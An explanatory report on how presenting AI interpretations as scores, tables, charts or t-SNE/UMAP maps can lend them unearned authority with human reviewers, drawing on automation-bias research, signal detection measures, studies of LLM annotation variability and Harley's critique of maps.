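# How output format lends unearned authority to AI interpretations, and what that means for oversight

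## What does it mean for a format to lend unearned authority?

An AI system that interprets texts, people or data must present its result in some form, such as a paragraph, score, chart, table, network diagram or map. That form can influence how readily people accept the result, regardless of its merits. Historians of science, cartographers and psychologists studied this influence in statistics, photographs and maps long before language models existed. It now matters for AI oversight too, because hospitals, companies and public bodies ask people to check AI output, and those people often look at the formatted result instead of the material behind it.

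Suppose a hospital gives an AI system 400 complaint letters and asks what the writers are unhappy about. The system might answer with a paragraph saying that many patients seem to mind the wait less than not being told how long it would last. A manager who approves that paragraph accepts a summary that still includes the word "seem" to mark its uncertainty.

The system might answer instead that 62% of the complaints concern communication. To accept this figure, the manager has to accept that "complaint about communication" is a category with a clear boundary and that the system put each of the 400 letters on the correct side of it, although the figure doesn't show how it sorted them. A table with a count and an average severity for each of four categories adds two assumptions, that the categories cover the letters without overlapping and that a severity of 3.8 means the same in every row.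 A map shows each letter as a dot, with similar letters close together and labels on coloured patches. To accept the map, the manager has to accept that distance on the page represents difference in meaning and that the patches reflect real groups among the letters.

So the manager takes on more with each step from paragraph to map, while the evidence remains the same 400 letters.

### Terms and measures

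*Output format* is the form in which an AI's result appears, as distinct from its content. An *interpretation* is a result that rests on judgement and could reasonably have been different, such as a classification, a summary, a rating or a grouping. All four answers about the letters are interpretations, but the number of letters, 400, is not. *Unearned authority* is acceptance that a result gains from its format rather than from its accuracy or support.

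A *reviewer* is any person whose task is to check, approve or correct an AI output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that flags bleeding in head scans. A radiologist reads the flags, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for a slow decline in the system's performance. All three are reviewers, and each may see the system's work in a different format.

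*Trust* is a person's stated attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) gives Lee and See's standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is what the person then does, and researchers measure it by whether the final decision follows the output.

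How much people say they trust an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow it. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged which university students were likely to drop out, with an AI's prediction in front of them. Their reported trust correlated with their rate of agreement with the AI at only 0.25, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed it no less often, so a researcher who had only the questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that they were more cautious.

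Reliance is good or bad depending on whether the output was right, so two further measures take that into account. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

*Appropriate reliance* gives credit for both kinds of correct decision:

appropriate reliance = (right outputs accepted + wrong outputs rejected) ÷ all outputs

The denominators differ, which matters when comparing studies. A reviewer who accepts 3 of 5 wrong outputs has an over-reliance of 60%, whether there are ten other outputs or a thousand. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas under the names "over-trust" and "appropriate trust", though it counts behaviour. It also measures the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, which other researchers call under-reliance.

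### Automation bias

People over-rely on machines for reasons unrelated to charts. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation even when contrary evidence is available. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, one-quarter made the same mistake. Following wrong advice in this way is an error of commission, while ignoring a drift in altitude because the autopilot has raised no alarm is an error of omission. The paper also distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they look at it and follow the machine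 anyway. The hospital manager who sees the 62% and leaves the letters unopened shows the weak form. One who reads thirty letters, finds that most concern something else, and still reports the 62% shows the strong form. People can also make the opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. After seeing a system fail, they may reject its advice even where it outperforms them. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of it.

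Unearned authority comes from a result's form, whereas automation bias is deference to a result because an automated system produced it. A surveyor's hand-drawn map can have unearned authority with no computer involved, and a pilot can show automation bias by deferring to a single line of plain text from an automated system. Both may influence someone reading an AI dashboard. An experiment that compared an AI's chart with a colleague's paragraph therefore couldn't show whether the format or the source influenced the reviewer.

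### Three reasons why a format might gain acceptance

People may have good reason to accept a table more readily than a paragraph, because the table may contain more information. If the paragraph uses the phrase "most letters" and the table lists 248, 71, 49 and 32, the table's reader learns more.

Or the format may *make the same information easier to use*. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. A list of coordinates and a plot of the same points are informationally equivalent but far from computationally equivalent, since a peak or a break in the curve is obvious in the plot but takes work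 to find in the list. Larkin and Simon attribute much of the advantage of diagrams to easier search, because the facts needed for one inference may be far apart in a sequence of sentences, while a diagram often puts them in one place.

A cluster map can show a reviewer errors that a percentage hides, such as twenty letters about parking in the middle of a patch labelled "communication". But how much the map helps depends on the reader. In Larkin and Simon's example, a chess expert sees an open file (a clear column of squares) where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. Someone who has never learned to read a cluster map may get only an impression of thoroughness from it.

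A format lends unearned authority only when it makes an interpretation look more credible, and readers accept it more often as a result, without adding any information about whether it is right or making it easier to check.

A display full of true information can still lend unearned authority if that information doesn't bear on what the reader has to judge. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, studied a model that predicted bar exam results from race and gender alone. They surrounded its predictions with panels of correct data that didn't help anyone judge whether the model was fair. Such panels are *trust junk*, a term they take from Wall and colleagues for explanatory material that raises trust in a model without helping anyone assess it.

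Most real formats mix these effects. A bar chart of the complaint categories makes them quicker to compare and also looks like something from a scientific report. Observing that managers accept bar charts doesn't show which effect persuaded them, so experiments must be designed to separate the two.

### What a clean test needs

First, the content has to be identical across formats. The hospital's four answers would fail as test materials because the table contains figures that the paragraph lacks. A fair pair would be the sentence "248 of the 400 letters mainly concern communication" and a chart with one bar for 248 and another for 152. Wang and colleagues came close to this with longer material. They had a language model lay out its reasoning as a set of linked claims, then produced both a text and a graph from that structure. They gave the text headings and bullet points so that it would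 not be at a disadvantage just for being a dense block of words. However, the graph showed short phrases until participants hovered over them, so the two groups had the same information available but did not initially see the same words.

Experiments that compare formats need to control wording as much as layout, because wording can also make a claim look well supported. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 real exchanges in which a chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had replied. They found that 31.9% of the chatbots' answers referred broadly to research, reports, experts or other outside authority, while 1.33% included a written web address. If the text in an experiment includes the phrase "research shows" and the chart does not, finding that people believe both equally would reveal little about charts, because the phrase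 may have made the text more convincing.

Some of the outputs also have to be wrong. If every output is right, more acceptance is always better, and there are no wrong answers from which to calculate a rate of over-reliance. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They had a model extract fifteen answers from news articles about threatened animals and found all fifteen to be accurate, so they had to create false counterparts, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta. They matched the false answers to the accurate ones in style and level of detail, so that nobody could identify them by appearance, and made about 30% of the answers that participants saw incorrect.

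That example also points to a limit of such experiments. An error of location is factual, so anyone with the source can confirm it. An interpretation is harder to mark right or wrong when other readings are also reasonable, and researchers who need to score answers tend to choose questions with clear right answers. Their findings about formats may therefore not apply to interpretations of complaint letters, where the typical error is a conclusion stronger than the letters support.

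Lastly, the experiment has to record behaviour as well as opinion. Spillner and colleagues show why a questionnaire is not enough, but their data also show that agreement with the AI has to be interpreted carefully. Their participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases overall. Among those who had first committed to their own answer, only 35% of disagreements ended with a switch to the AI's view. Much of the agreement therefore came from people who would have given the same answer unaided, and the format can't have caused that agreement.

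### Wariness and better judgement

Even a well-built experiment can mislead if it reports only how often people accept wrong outputs. Suppose a hospital reviewer accepts 90% of an AI's right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. The hospital replaces an impressive dashboard with plain text, and the rates fall to 70% and 40%. Over-reliance has dropped by a third, but only because the reviewer now rejects more outputs, right and wrong alike, and the gap between the two rates is still 30 points. If the rates had instead moved to 90% and 30%, the reviewer would still accept as many right outputs while catching half of the errors they accepted before.

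Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, puts numbers on this difference. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to human oversight, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to model how well job candidates check an AI's work. The theory splits a reviewer's behaviour into two quantities. Discrimination, written d′, is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Bias, written c, is the general inclination to accept or reject. If R is the share of right outputs accepted and W the share of wrong outputs accepted, then

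d′ = z(R) − z(W)  and  c = −½ [z(R) + z(W)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance.

| Reviewer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | c | Appropriate reliance if 20% are wrong | Appropriate reliance if 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80% | 65% |
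| Warier | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 68% | 65% |
| More discerning | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 86% | 80% |

By this measure, the warier reviewer has become slightly worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Appropriate reliance is also an imperfect guide because it depends on how often the AI errs, as the last two columns show. If the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect outputs drop equally, appropriate reliance falls when most outputs are correct, stays the same when half are, and rises when most are incorrect. In a study like that of Irons and colleagues, with 30% of answers incorrect, a participant who accepted every answer without reading it would score 70% on appropriate reliance.

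We can recognise unearned authority in data using signal detection measures. If the content is identical, a format that only looks more credible should raise acceptance of both right and wrong outputs, which lowers the criterion (c) and leaves sensitivity (d′) about the same. A format that makes errors easier to see should raise d′.

There seems to be plenty of room for formats of the useful kind. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When people's own first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a positive c, so these people were, if anything, too reluctant to change their minds. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, a display that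 made them defer more often, even for no good reason, could have improved their average score. But they would also have accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

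## What disappears when an AI's interpretation becomes a score, a table or a map?

Suppose the hospital now asks how many of its 400 letters complain about delay. A careful reader would find 180 that clearly do, 100 that clearly don't, and 120 that could be read either way. One of the 120 might read, "I could have coped with four hours if anybody had told me it would be four hours." The writer did have a long wait, but the complaint seems to be that nobody told them how long it would be.

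A bar chart needs a single figure, which here depends on how the 120 ambiguous letters are counted. The bar shows 45% if none of them count, 60% if half do, and 75% if all do. Leaving them out and dividing by the remaining 280 letters gives 64%. A manager who sees only the bar can't tell which rule produced it, even though the rule determines whether the chart shows delay troubling a minority of the writers or most of them.

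Placing the ambiguous letters is one of six decisions that somebody, or some piece of software, makes between the letters and the chart.

| Step | Judgement about the letters | What the finished chart shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing categories | Whether "delay" includes silence about a delay, and whether a letter can have two subjects | The category's name, without its definition |
| Forcing each letter into a field | Where the 120 ambiguous letters go | Nothing, unless there is a bar for "unclear" |
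| Dropping hedges | That "seems to be about the wait" can become "delay" | Nothing |
| Setting a threshold | How strong the signs must be before a letter counts | Usually nothing, sometimes a footnote |
| Aggregating | That every letter weighs the same and mistakes roughly cancel out | The total, without the mix of letters behind it |
| Choosing axes and colours | Which differences should look large or alarming | The axis and the colours, without the reason for them |

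### Categories and forced choices

The first decision can matter more than all the others. In the hospital's original table, each letter went under one main subject, and the largest category after communication held 71 letters, so delay could have accounted for at most 18% of letters. If the hospital instead counts every letter that complains about delay at all, the figure is at least 45%. No letter is misread in either count; the share rises because a letter about an unexplained wait can now count under both communication and delay.

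People also agree more on some categories than on others. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models sort 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three, all PhD students, also sorted the texts themselves, using the same written instructions. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the three people scored 0.87 on whether a text contained negative campaigning and −0.02 on whether its rhetoric was emotive. A bar chart of how often each category appeared would not show this difference in agreement.

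Some of that disagreement came from vague instructions. In one study of references to an adversary's domestic politics, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised human agreement from 0.27 to 0.64. A model's confidence doesn't show that its definition is right, because a model can be confident within the wrong framework, according to a Caltech article on AI labelling.

Better instructions don't settle every case. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models' average agreement with one of the students was about 0.89 on texts where the other two students agreed, and 0.66 where those two disagreed. The models also disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues warn that labelling every unclear text "no" may raise agreement while making the measure less valid. That rule could give the hospital very consistent labels and a repeatable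 figure of 45% that understates the complaints about delay.

Their alternative is to calculate the lowest and highest figures that the ambiguous texts allow. If Y is 1 for a letter labelled "delay" and 0 otherwise, A is 1 for an ambiguous letter and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of letters, then

lowest share = Σ(1 − A)Y ÷ N  and  highest share = lowest share + ΣA ÷ N

For the hospital, this gives a range from 45% (180 ÷ 400) to 75% ((180 + 120) ÷ 400). Experiments on interface design would need to test whether reviewers make better decisions when a display includes such a range.

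Sometimes a language model fails to produce a score or label. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran a study that used language models to measure personality traits in text. Several models gave no usable label for some inputs, even after repeated attempts, because they broke the required format or produced arbitrary text. Someone then has to decide whether to drop those cases or fill them in by other means, and that decision may not appear in the finished table.

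### Hedges and numeric confidence

Dashboards often replace a hedge with a confidence score, which looks like a more exact version of it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tests whether a model expresses the same uncertainty in hedges and in scores. The study used one small model, Qwen3-4B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and 450 short logic stories. In a typical story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The clues leave only one possibility in 150 stories and more than one in the other 300, where the model ought to be unsure.

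The model responded to each story in three ways. It completed a sentence, where "is" counted as certain and "might be" as uncertain; it answered with the option of saying "I don't know"; and it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. In the uncertain stories, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of sentence completions, 27% of answers where it could say it didn't know, and 80% of numerical ratings, even though any rating below 5 counted as uncertain. The 14% excludes 61 answers that listed the possibilities or repeated the clues. Including them would lower it to 11% and widen the gap between the sentences and the ratings.

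The researchers then examined the model with transcoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can label and adjust. They found a small group of features that pushes the model towards words like "might"; when these are only weakly active, the model uses "is" instead. Strengthening the top 20 corrected about 94% of the errors in words and 30 of the 82 errors in the "I don't know" version, but only 1 of the 241 numeric errors. In those numeric cases, the model had given the answer "5" an average probability of 95%.

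The 80% is not a general error rate for AI confidence scores. Mazzaccara and colleagues note that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce overconfidence. A logic story also has a correct degree of certainty, unlike a complaint letter. The numeric prompt asked for confidence in a yes-or-no answer that the model had not written out, so the task may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a good reason to test a confidence column before relying on it in place of written hedges.

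### Thresholds and totals

A score that feeds a count needs a cut-off. Suppose the system scores each letter from 0 to 100 on how much it concerns delay. The 180 clear letters score above 70, the 100 unrelated ones score below 30, and the 120 ambiguous ones are spread evenly in between. A cut-off of 70 counts 45% of the letters as concerning delay, a cut-off of 50 counts 60%, and a cut-off of 30 counts 75%. A software setting now settles the disagreement about how to read the 120 ambiguous letters, and a manager might never learn that the setting exists.

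Adding up the labels then hides where the errors fall. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patients, half of whom took a new antibiotic that raised the risk of a side effect. The true size of the effect was 1.0 on their statistical scale. Three simulated annotators labelled the patients' records:

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
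| Makes mistakes at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth because its mistakes were unrelated to who took the drug. A hospital that compares wards can likewise be misled if the system's mistakes differ from ward to ward. If the system recognises blunt complaints more reliably than polite ones, and one ward's patients are politer, that ward's bar on the chart will be too short, and collecting more letters won't correct it.

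A reader also can't apply one standard correction to AI labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three small models on six tweet-classification tasks and found that their errors didn't all run in the same direction. One model, Zephyr, tended to avoid labelling material as harmful, so a chart built on its labels would show too little harm.

### The model behind the labels

A chart seldom shows which model, prompt and settings were used to sort its material, yet changing them can change the conclusion. Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. Trained raters had scored the children's essays, giving an effect size of 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the essays with the same rubric. Every model's scores showed a benefit, but the effect sizes ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Their second case was a study of Russian state television,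 which had found that the channel linked Russian officials with good economic news more than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result.

The same thing happens with stronger models. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, asked three frontier models to rate how exposed work tasks are to AI. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest. When they used the ratings to estimate AI's effect on county labour markets, one model's ratings gave a significant negative effect and another's gave an insignificant positive effect.

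Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem on a larger scale by repeating 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and using the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With human labels as the standard, the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses and small models for half. The most common error was missing a real effect. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error. Even so, a researcher free to pick among the models and a handful of rewordings could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no effect. Rewording a prompt may make little difference on average but still change whether a borderline result is statistically significant.

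Following the usual prompting advice doesn't remove this variation. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on four political science tasks and found that no model was consistently best. Asking a model to play a role or to reason step by step improved the labels for some combinations of model and task and made them worse for others.

The evidence on model settings is less consistent. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, the most influential setting for label quality. But *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) tested three models at four temperatures between 0.01 and 1.00 and found that performance barely changed. Its questions included how many entries in a set were positive, and such a total can stay the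 same even if individual labels change. For now, the choice of model seems a bigger concern than its settings.

People vary too, and Nakamura and colleagues reject the assumption that human labels are correct whenever a model differs from them. In their seven more reliable studies, the three students agreed with one another at an average of 0.61, while every model except the oldest agreed with the students at between 0.47 and 0.64. This is fair evidence against the claim that the models read worse than people, though the students had no training or practice round, which would probably have raised their agreement with one another. But it doesn't help the manager with the bar chart, because a dashboard that runs on one model uses that model's labels without checking them against another's. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that a study with human coders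 would not rely on one person's labels without such a check.

### Axes, colours and Drucker's objection

Suppose two wards have delay figures of 60% and 63%. On an axis that starts at zero, the bars look nearly equal. On an axis that starts at 58%, the second bar is two and a half times as tall as the first, and if the designer turns bars red above 61%, only the second ward appears to have a problem. This is the most visible of the six decisions, since anyone can read the axis, but the chart doesn't show why the designer chose 58% or 61%.

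In "Humanities Approaches to Graphical Display" (2011), the digital humanities scholar Johanna Drucker argues that scholars should speak of *capta* (Latin for "things taken") instead of *data* ("things given"), because somebody has to decide what to count before there is anything to count. Her example is a bar chart comparing the percentages of men and women in several countries. Whoever draws it has to decide what a nation is, whether migrants and people in transit belong to it, how long "the present" lasts, and that everyone falls into one of two genders. Statisticians know this, she writes, but the chart's clean form hides these decisions, so readers take them for a description of the world. The historian of cartography J. B. Harley had made a similar argument about maps two decades earlier.

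Drucker thinks that marking uncertainty on an ordinary chart, with shading or blurred edges, only partly solves the problem, because the underlying grid still presents the categories as fixed. She wants graphics whose basic structure depends on a point of view, such as a timeline that stretches for someone at a bus stop who is late for work. She concedes that these would need more labelling than standard charts. A hospital reviewer with 400 letters to check would probably find them hard to use. Lavin (2021) returned to the essay ten years later in *Why Digital Humanists Should Emphasize Situated Data over Capta* and argued for keeping the word "data" but qualifying it with "situated".

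Drucker's essay argues that charts leave things out, but it doesn't measure whether they mislead readers. Prose leaves things out too. The sentence "most letters mention delay" depends on a category and a cut-off, just as the bar does. Turning a reading into categories can even reveal hidden judgements, as it did when Nakamura and colleagues had to write down what their vague category meant. However, a writer can express doubt in a sentence by adding a word like "seems", which a bar has no room for.

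### Maps made from embeddings

A map of texts adds another layer of decisions. A language model first turns each letter into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that letters with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists are positions in a space with a thousand dimensions, which nobody can draw, so a second program has to place each letter on a flat page. The usual choices are t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018).

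t-SNE starts with the distance d between each letter i and every other letter j, and converts it into a share of closeness:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

The shares for each letter add up to 1. The program picks σᵢ separately for each letter so that all of them have about the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which the user sets. The program then places the letters on the page, calculates similar shares from the distances on the page, and moves the letters until the two sets of shares match as closely as it can get them. UMAP links each letter to its nearest neighbours and looks for an arrangement that preserves the links.

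Both methods therefore keep close neighbours together but distort most other distances. Because σᵢ adjusts to how crowded each letter's surroundings are, tight and loose groups look alike. In an example from *t-viSNE* (2020), t-SNE draws three clusters of different density at roughly the same size. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier tests in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* and concluded that the methods are suitable for finding neighbours and groups, but not for comparing how far apart groups are, how dense they are or how cleanly they separate. If "parking" lies next to "food" on the hospital's map and far from "delay", the manager shouldn't conclude that complaints about parking resemble complaints about food. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists who map cells in this way, warns that a second run may also arrange the groups differently.

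Even the gaps between clusters can mislead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, start from a property of the formula above. Adding the same amount C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the map stays the same. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between letters in the same group and 9 between letters in different groups. Adding 1,000 makes these 1,001 and 1,009. All the letters are now almost equally unlike one another, but t-SNE still draws the same separate clusters.

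Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. The clusters do reflect which texts are nearest to which, but the map doesn't show how slight the differences are. When all the texts are nearly the same distance apart, changing the squared distances by 1% can produce a completely different map. Earlier proofs establish only that if the data fall into well-separated groups, t-SNE will show them. The researchers have no proof for UMAP, but their experiments suggest it has similar weaknesses.

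Researchers disagree about how well these maps show unusual texts. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as good for spotting outliers, partly because people in a user study spotted them better with these two methods than with the alternatives. Bergam and colleagues prove that no t-SNE map can place one point extremely far from all the others, however extreme it is in the data. When they mapped 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary transactions, while principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that preserves large distances better, mostly kept them apart. This result matters more for oversight than the user study does, because a single letter that alleges abuse could end up inside a patch labelled "staff attitude".

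Specialists have published such warnings for years, with little effect on practice. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and found that researchers often applied both to tasks they don't suit. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The mismatches don't always lead to wrong conclusions, and the papers all come from one field. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found PCA far more common than either method in biology, chemistry, physics and business, though researchers there also used their maps to confirm ideas as well as to look for them.

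Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 people who make such maps in their research. Five said they had trouble choosing which version to publish because the picture changed so much with the settings. Three said they used UMAP because peer reviewers might have criticized a less familiar method.

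## Why do maps look like facts and not arguments?

Someone reading a road atlas is in much the same position as the manager with the map of letters. Somebody decided what to include and how prominent to make each feature, but the finished page shows only the result. Geographers have argued about this since the 1980s, and some have begun to test how readers respond.

### What every map leaves out

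Every map has to omit and distort, a point the geographer Mark Monmonier made the starting point of *How to Lie with Maps* (1991). For example, on a map at a scale of 1:100,000, a road 7 metres wide would be a line 0.07 millimetres wide if drawn to scale, which is hard to see. The mapmaker therefore draws a line of perhaps half a millimetre, which covers 50 metres of ground. The houses along the road would lie under that line, so the mapmaker has to move them or leave them out. The resulting map is more useful to a driver than one drawn strictly to scale.

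Flattening the globe adds another distortion. The Mercator projection stretches lengths by a factor of 1 ÷ cos(latitude) and areas by the square of that factor. At 60° north, near Oslo, land appears four times as large as it would at the equator. Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is some 14 times larger. The projection is useful for navigation because it shows a course with a constant compass bearing as a straight line, but it is a poor choice for comparing the sizes of countries.

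Distortion of this kind is not deceit. But it does mean that a map always reflects somebody's view of what its readers need.

### Harley's argument

Harley argues in *Deconstructing the Map* (1989) that readers treat maps as plain records because mapmakers follow two sets of rules and acknowledge only one, the rules about accuracy. Since the seventeenth century, European mapmakers have held that the things they map exist independently of the mapmaker, that mathematics can describe those things, that only systematic measurement leads to the truth about them, and that other people can check the result. These rules also gave the profession a way to dismiss maps that didn't follow them. For example, a "Media Map Watch" began in Britain in 1984, and several hundred members of geographic and cartographic societies sent in thousands of media maps and diagrams to have their errors counted.

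The unstated rules come from the mapmaker's society. One is that people put their own territory at the centre of the world. Another is, in Harley's phrase, "the more powerful, the more prominent".

Harley illustrates the second rule with a map of Paris that Jacques Gomboust, the king's engineer, surveyed in 1652. He takes his reading of it from the French scholar Louis Marin. Gomboust drew the churches and important mansions to look like the real buildings, but marked private houses with identical dots. He also printed a letter on the map, which Harley cites as an example of how mapmakers justify their methods in writing. The survey gave readers good reason to believe that a church stood where Gomboust put it, but no reason to think that a mansion deserved a detailed drawing and a private house only a dot. Both judgements appeared on the same sheet in the same ink. Harley argues that such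 maps are persuasive because the rules of measurement and the rules of society reinforce each other in one image. In this report's terms, the ranking of the buildings gains unearned authority from the accuracy of the streets.

Gomboust probably didn't set out to rank anyone. Harley thinks that mapmakers usually take such hierarchies for granted, as their readers do.

Older maps often carried a coat of arms or a portrait of the monarch, which showed whose authority stood behind them. Modern maps lack this decoration, but Harley argues that their precision and plainness now serve the same purpose. He calls this the "rhetoric of neutrality". Selecting, omitting, simplifying and classifying all serve somebody's purpose, so in his view every map is an argument, and the lack of ornament makes the argument less obvious.

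Harley then distinguishes two kinds of power. External power is what rulers and institutions exercise over maps and through them, by commissioning surveys, keeping some maps secret, falsifying others, and using maps to fix borders and plan wars. Internal power comes from the ordinary work of making a map, such as choosing categories and deciding which places get large letters, and nobody has to intend it. In colonial North America, Harley writes, Europeans found it easy to draw boundaries across the lands of Indian nations without any sense that these were political communities. A mapmaker who had never marked those nations' territories would have contributed to this even if everything on the map was accurate.

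### How the author drops out of sight

Harley draws a good deal on Denis Wood and John Fels, whose article "Designs on Signs" (1986) examined the official highway map of North Carolina. As Harley describes it, one side has a ferry schedule, a welcome from the governor, a motorist's prayer and photographs of attractions. The photographs include an antelope at the state zoo but no cities. The other side shows a network of coloured roads, with the state flag, bird, flower and insect around the title.

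Wood and Fels borrowed the idea of myth from the French critic Roland Barthes, who used the word for a set of signs that makes something people have arranged seem natural. North Carolina's government published this map and distributed millions of copies to promote itself, but drivers looking for a turning had no reason to think about that. They saw a state made up of roads, with towns where the roads meet. The colours and symbols looked like features of the state rather than choices its government had made.

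Wood and Fels extended the argument to technical features. Some topographic maps include several reference grids, a diagram of magnetic error, and a reliability diagram, which is an inset showing which areas are based on better surveys. Wood and Fels counted all of these as claims to authority, although a careful reader can use each one to check the map. Experiments are needed to tell whether displaying uncertainty makes readers more cautious or more impressed, and one of the studies below addresses this question.

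If maps favour whoever makes them, people who dispute a map can respond by making their own. The geographer Nancy Peluso introduced the term *counter-mapping* in 1995 to describe how villagers in Kalimantan, Indonesia, worked with activists to map their claims to forests that government maps assigned to the state. Counter-mappers often want their maps to look as precise and official as the ones they dispute, because officials take such maps seriously. They accept and apply Harley's account of how maps persuade.

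### Objections to Harley

*Introductory Essay* (Kitchin, Dodge and Perkins, 2011) collects the main criticisms. One is that Harley and his followers used social theory superficially. Harley relied on the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault, but his endnotes cite Derrida largely through other people's commentaries. He also acknowledged that the two thinkers are partly incompatible and that he was borrowing selectively from both. This weakens his claim to be "deconstructing" anything in Derrida's sense, but the example of Paris doesn't depend on either philosopher.

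Critics also said that Harley caricatured mapmakers. Anne Godlewska replied in 1989 that most of the cartographers she knew had a subtle and critical sense of their work and didn't regard it as objective knowledge. Jeremy Black accused critical cartographers of choosing their evidence to suggest a conspiracy. That charge fits some of Harley's language better than his argument, since the internal power he described doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But Godlewska's reply suggests that the people who believe maps are neutral are mainly those who read them.

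Harley's argument is persuasive about what mapmakers select and emphasise, but it is weakest on whether they put things in the right place. In 1988 the Soviet Union admitted that it had falsified its maps for decades, which Harley mentions mainly to mock the Western mapmakers who congratulated themselves on their own honesty. But when a map deliberately puts a town in the wrong place, a traveller can find this out by going there. Gomboust's map could pass that test, but the test can't settle whether a mansion deserves more ink than a bakery. Harley half concedes this weakness when he says that the North Carolina map's emblems don't stop anyone getting from A to B.

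Working cartographers have largely ignored the debate. Kitchin and colleagues think this is partly because it offers them little beyond advice to be aware of their power. Barbara Petchenik gave another reason in 1985: people who make and sell maps for a living are too busy to write about theory.

Rob Kitchin and Martin Dodge questioned the assumption, shared by Harley and his opponents, that a map has a fixed meaning for a scholar to uncover. They argued in 2007 that people remake a map each time they use it, and that the result depends on their skill, their knowledge and the problem they want to solve. A hiker with the highway map may see only a route to the trailhead, while a county official may see evidence that the county needs another road. On this view, a map's authority comes from how people use it, so researchers cannot establish how much it has without asking its readers.

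### Do readers trust maps more than words?

Cartographers have long said that people trust maps too much. Prestby, in *Situating Trust in Cartography* (2025), groups their explanations into five kinds. Maps traditionally came from expert institutions, they seem to consist of measurements, they look like the places they show, people use them all the time, and they provide information that is hard to get any other way. He links each explanation to a known psychological effect, but finds little evidence that maps themselves produce that effect.

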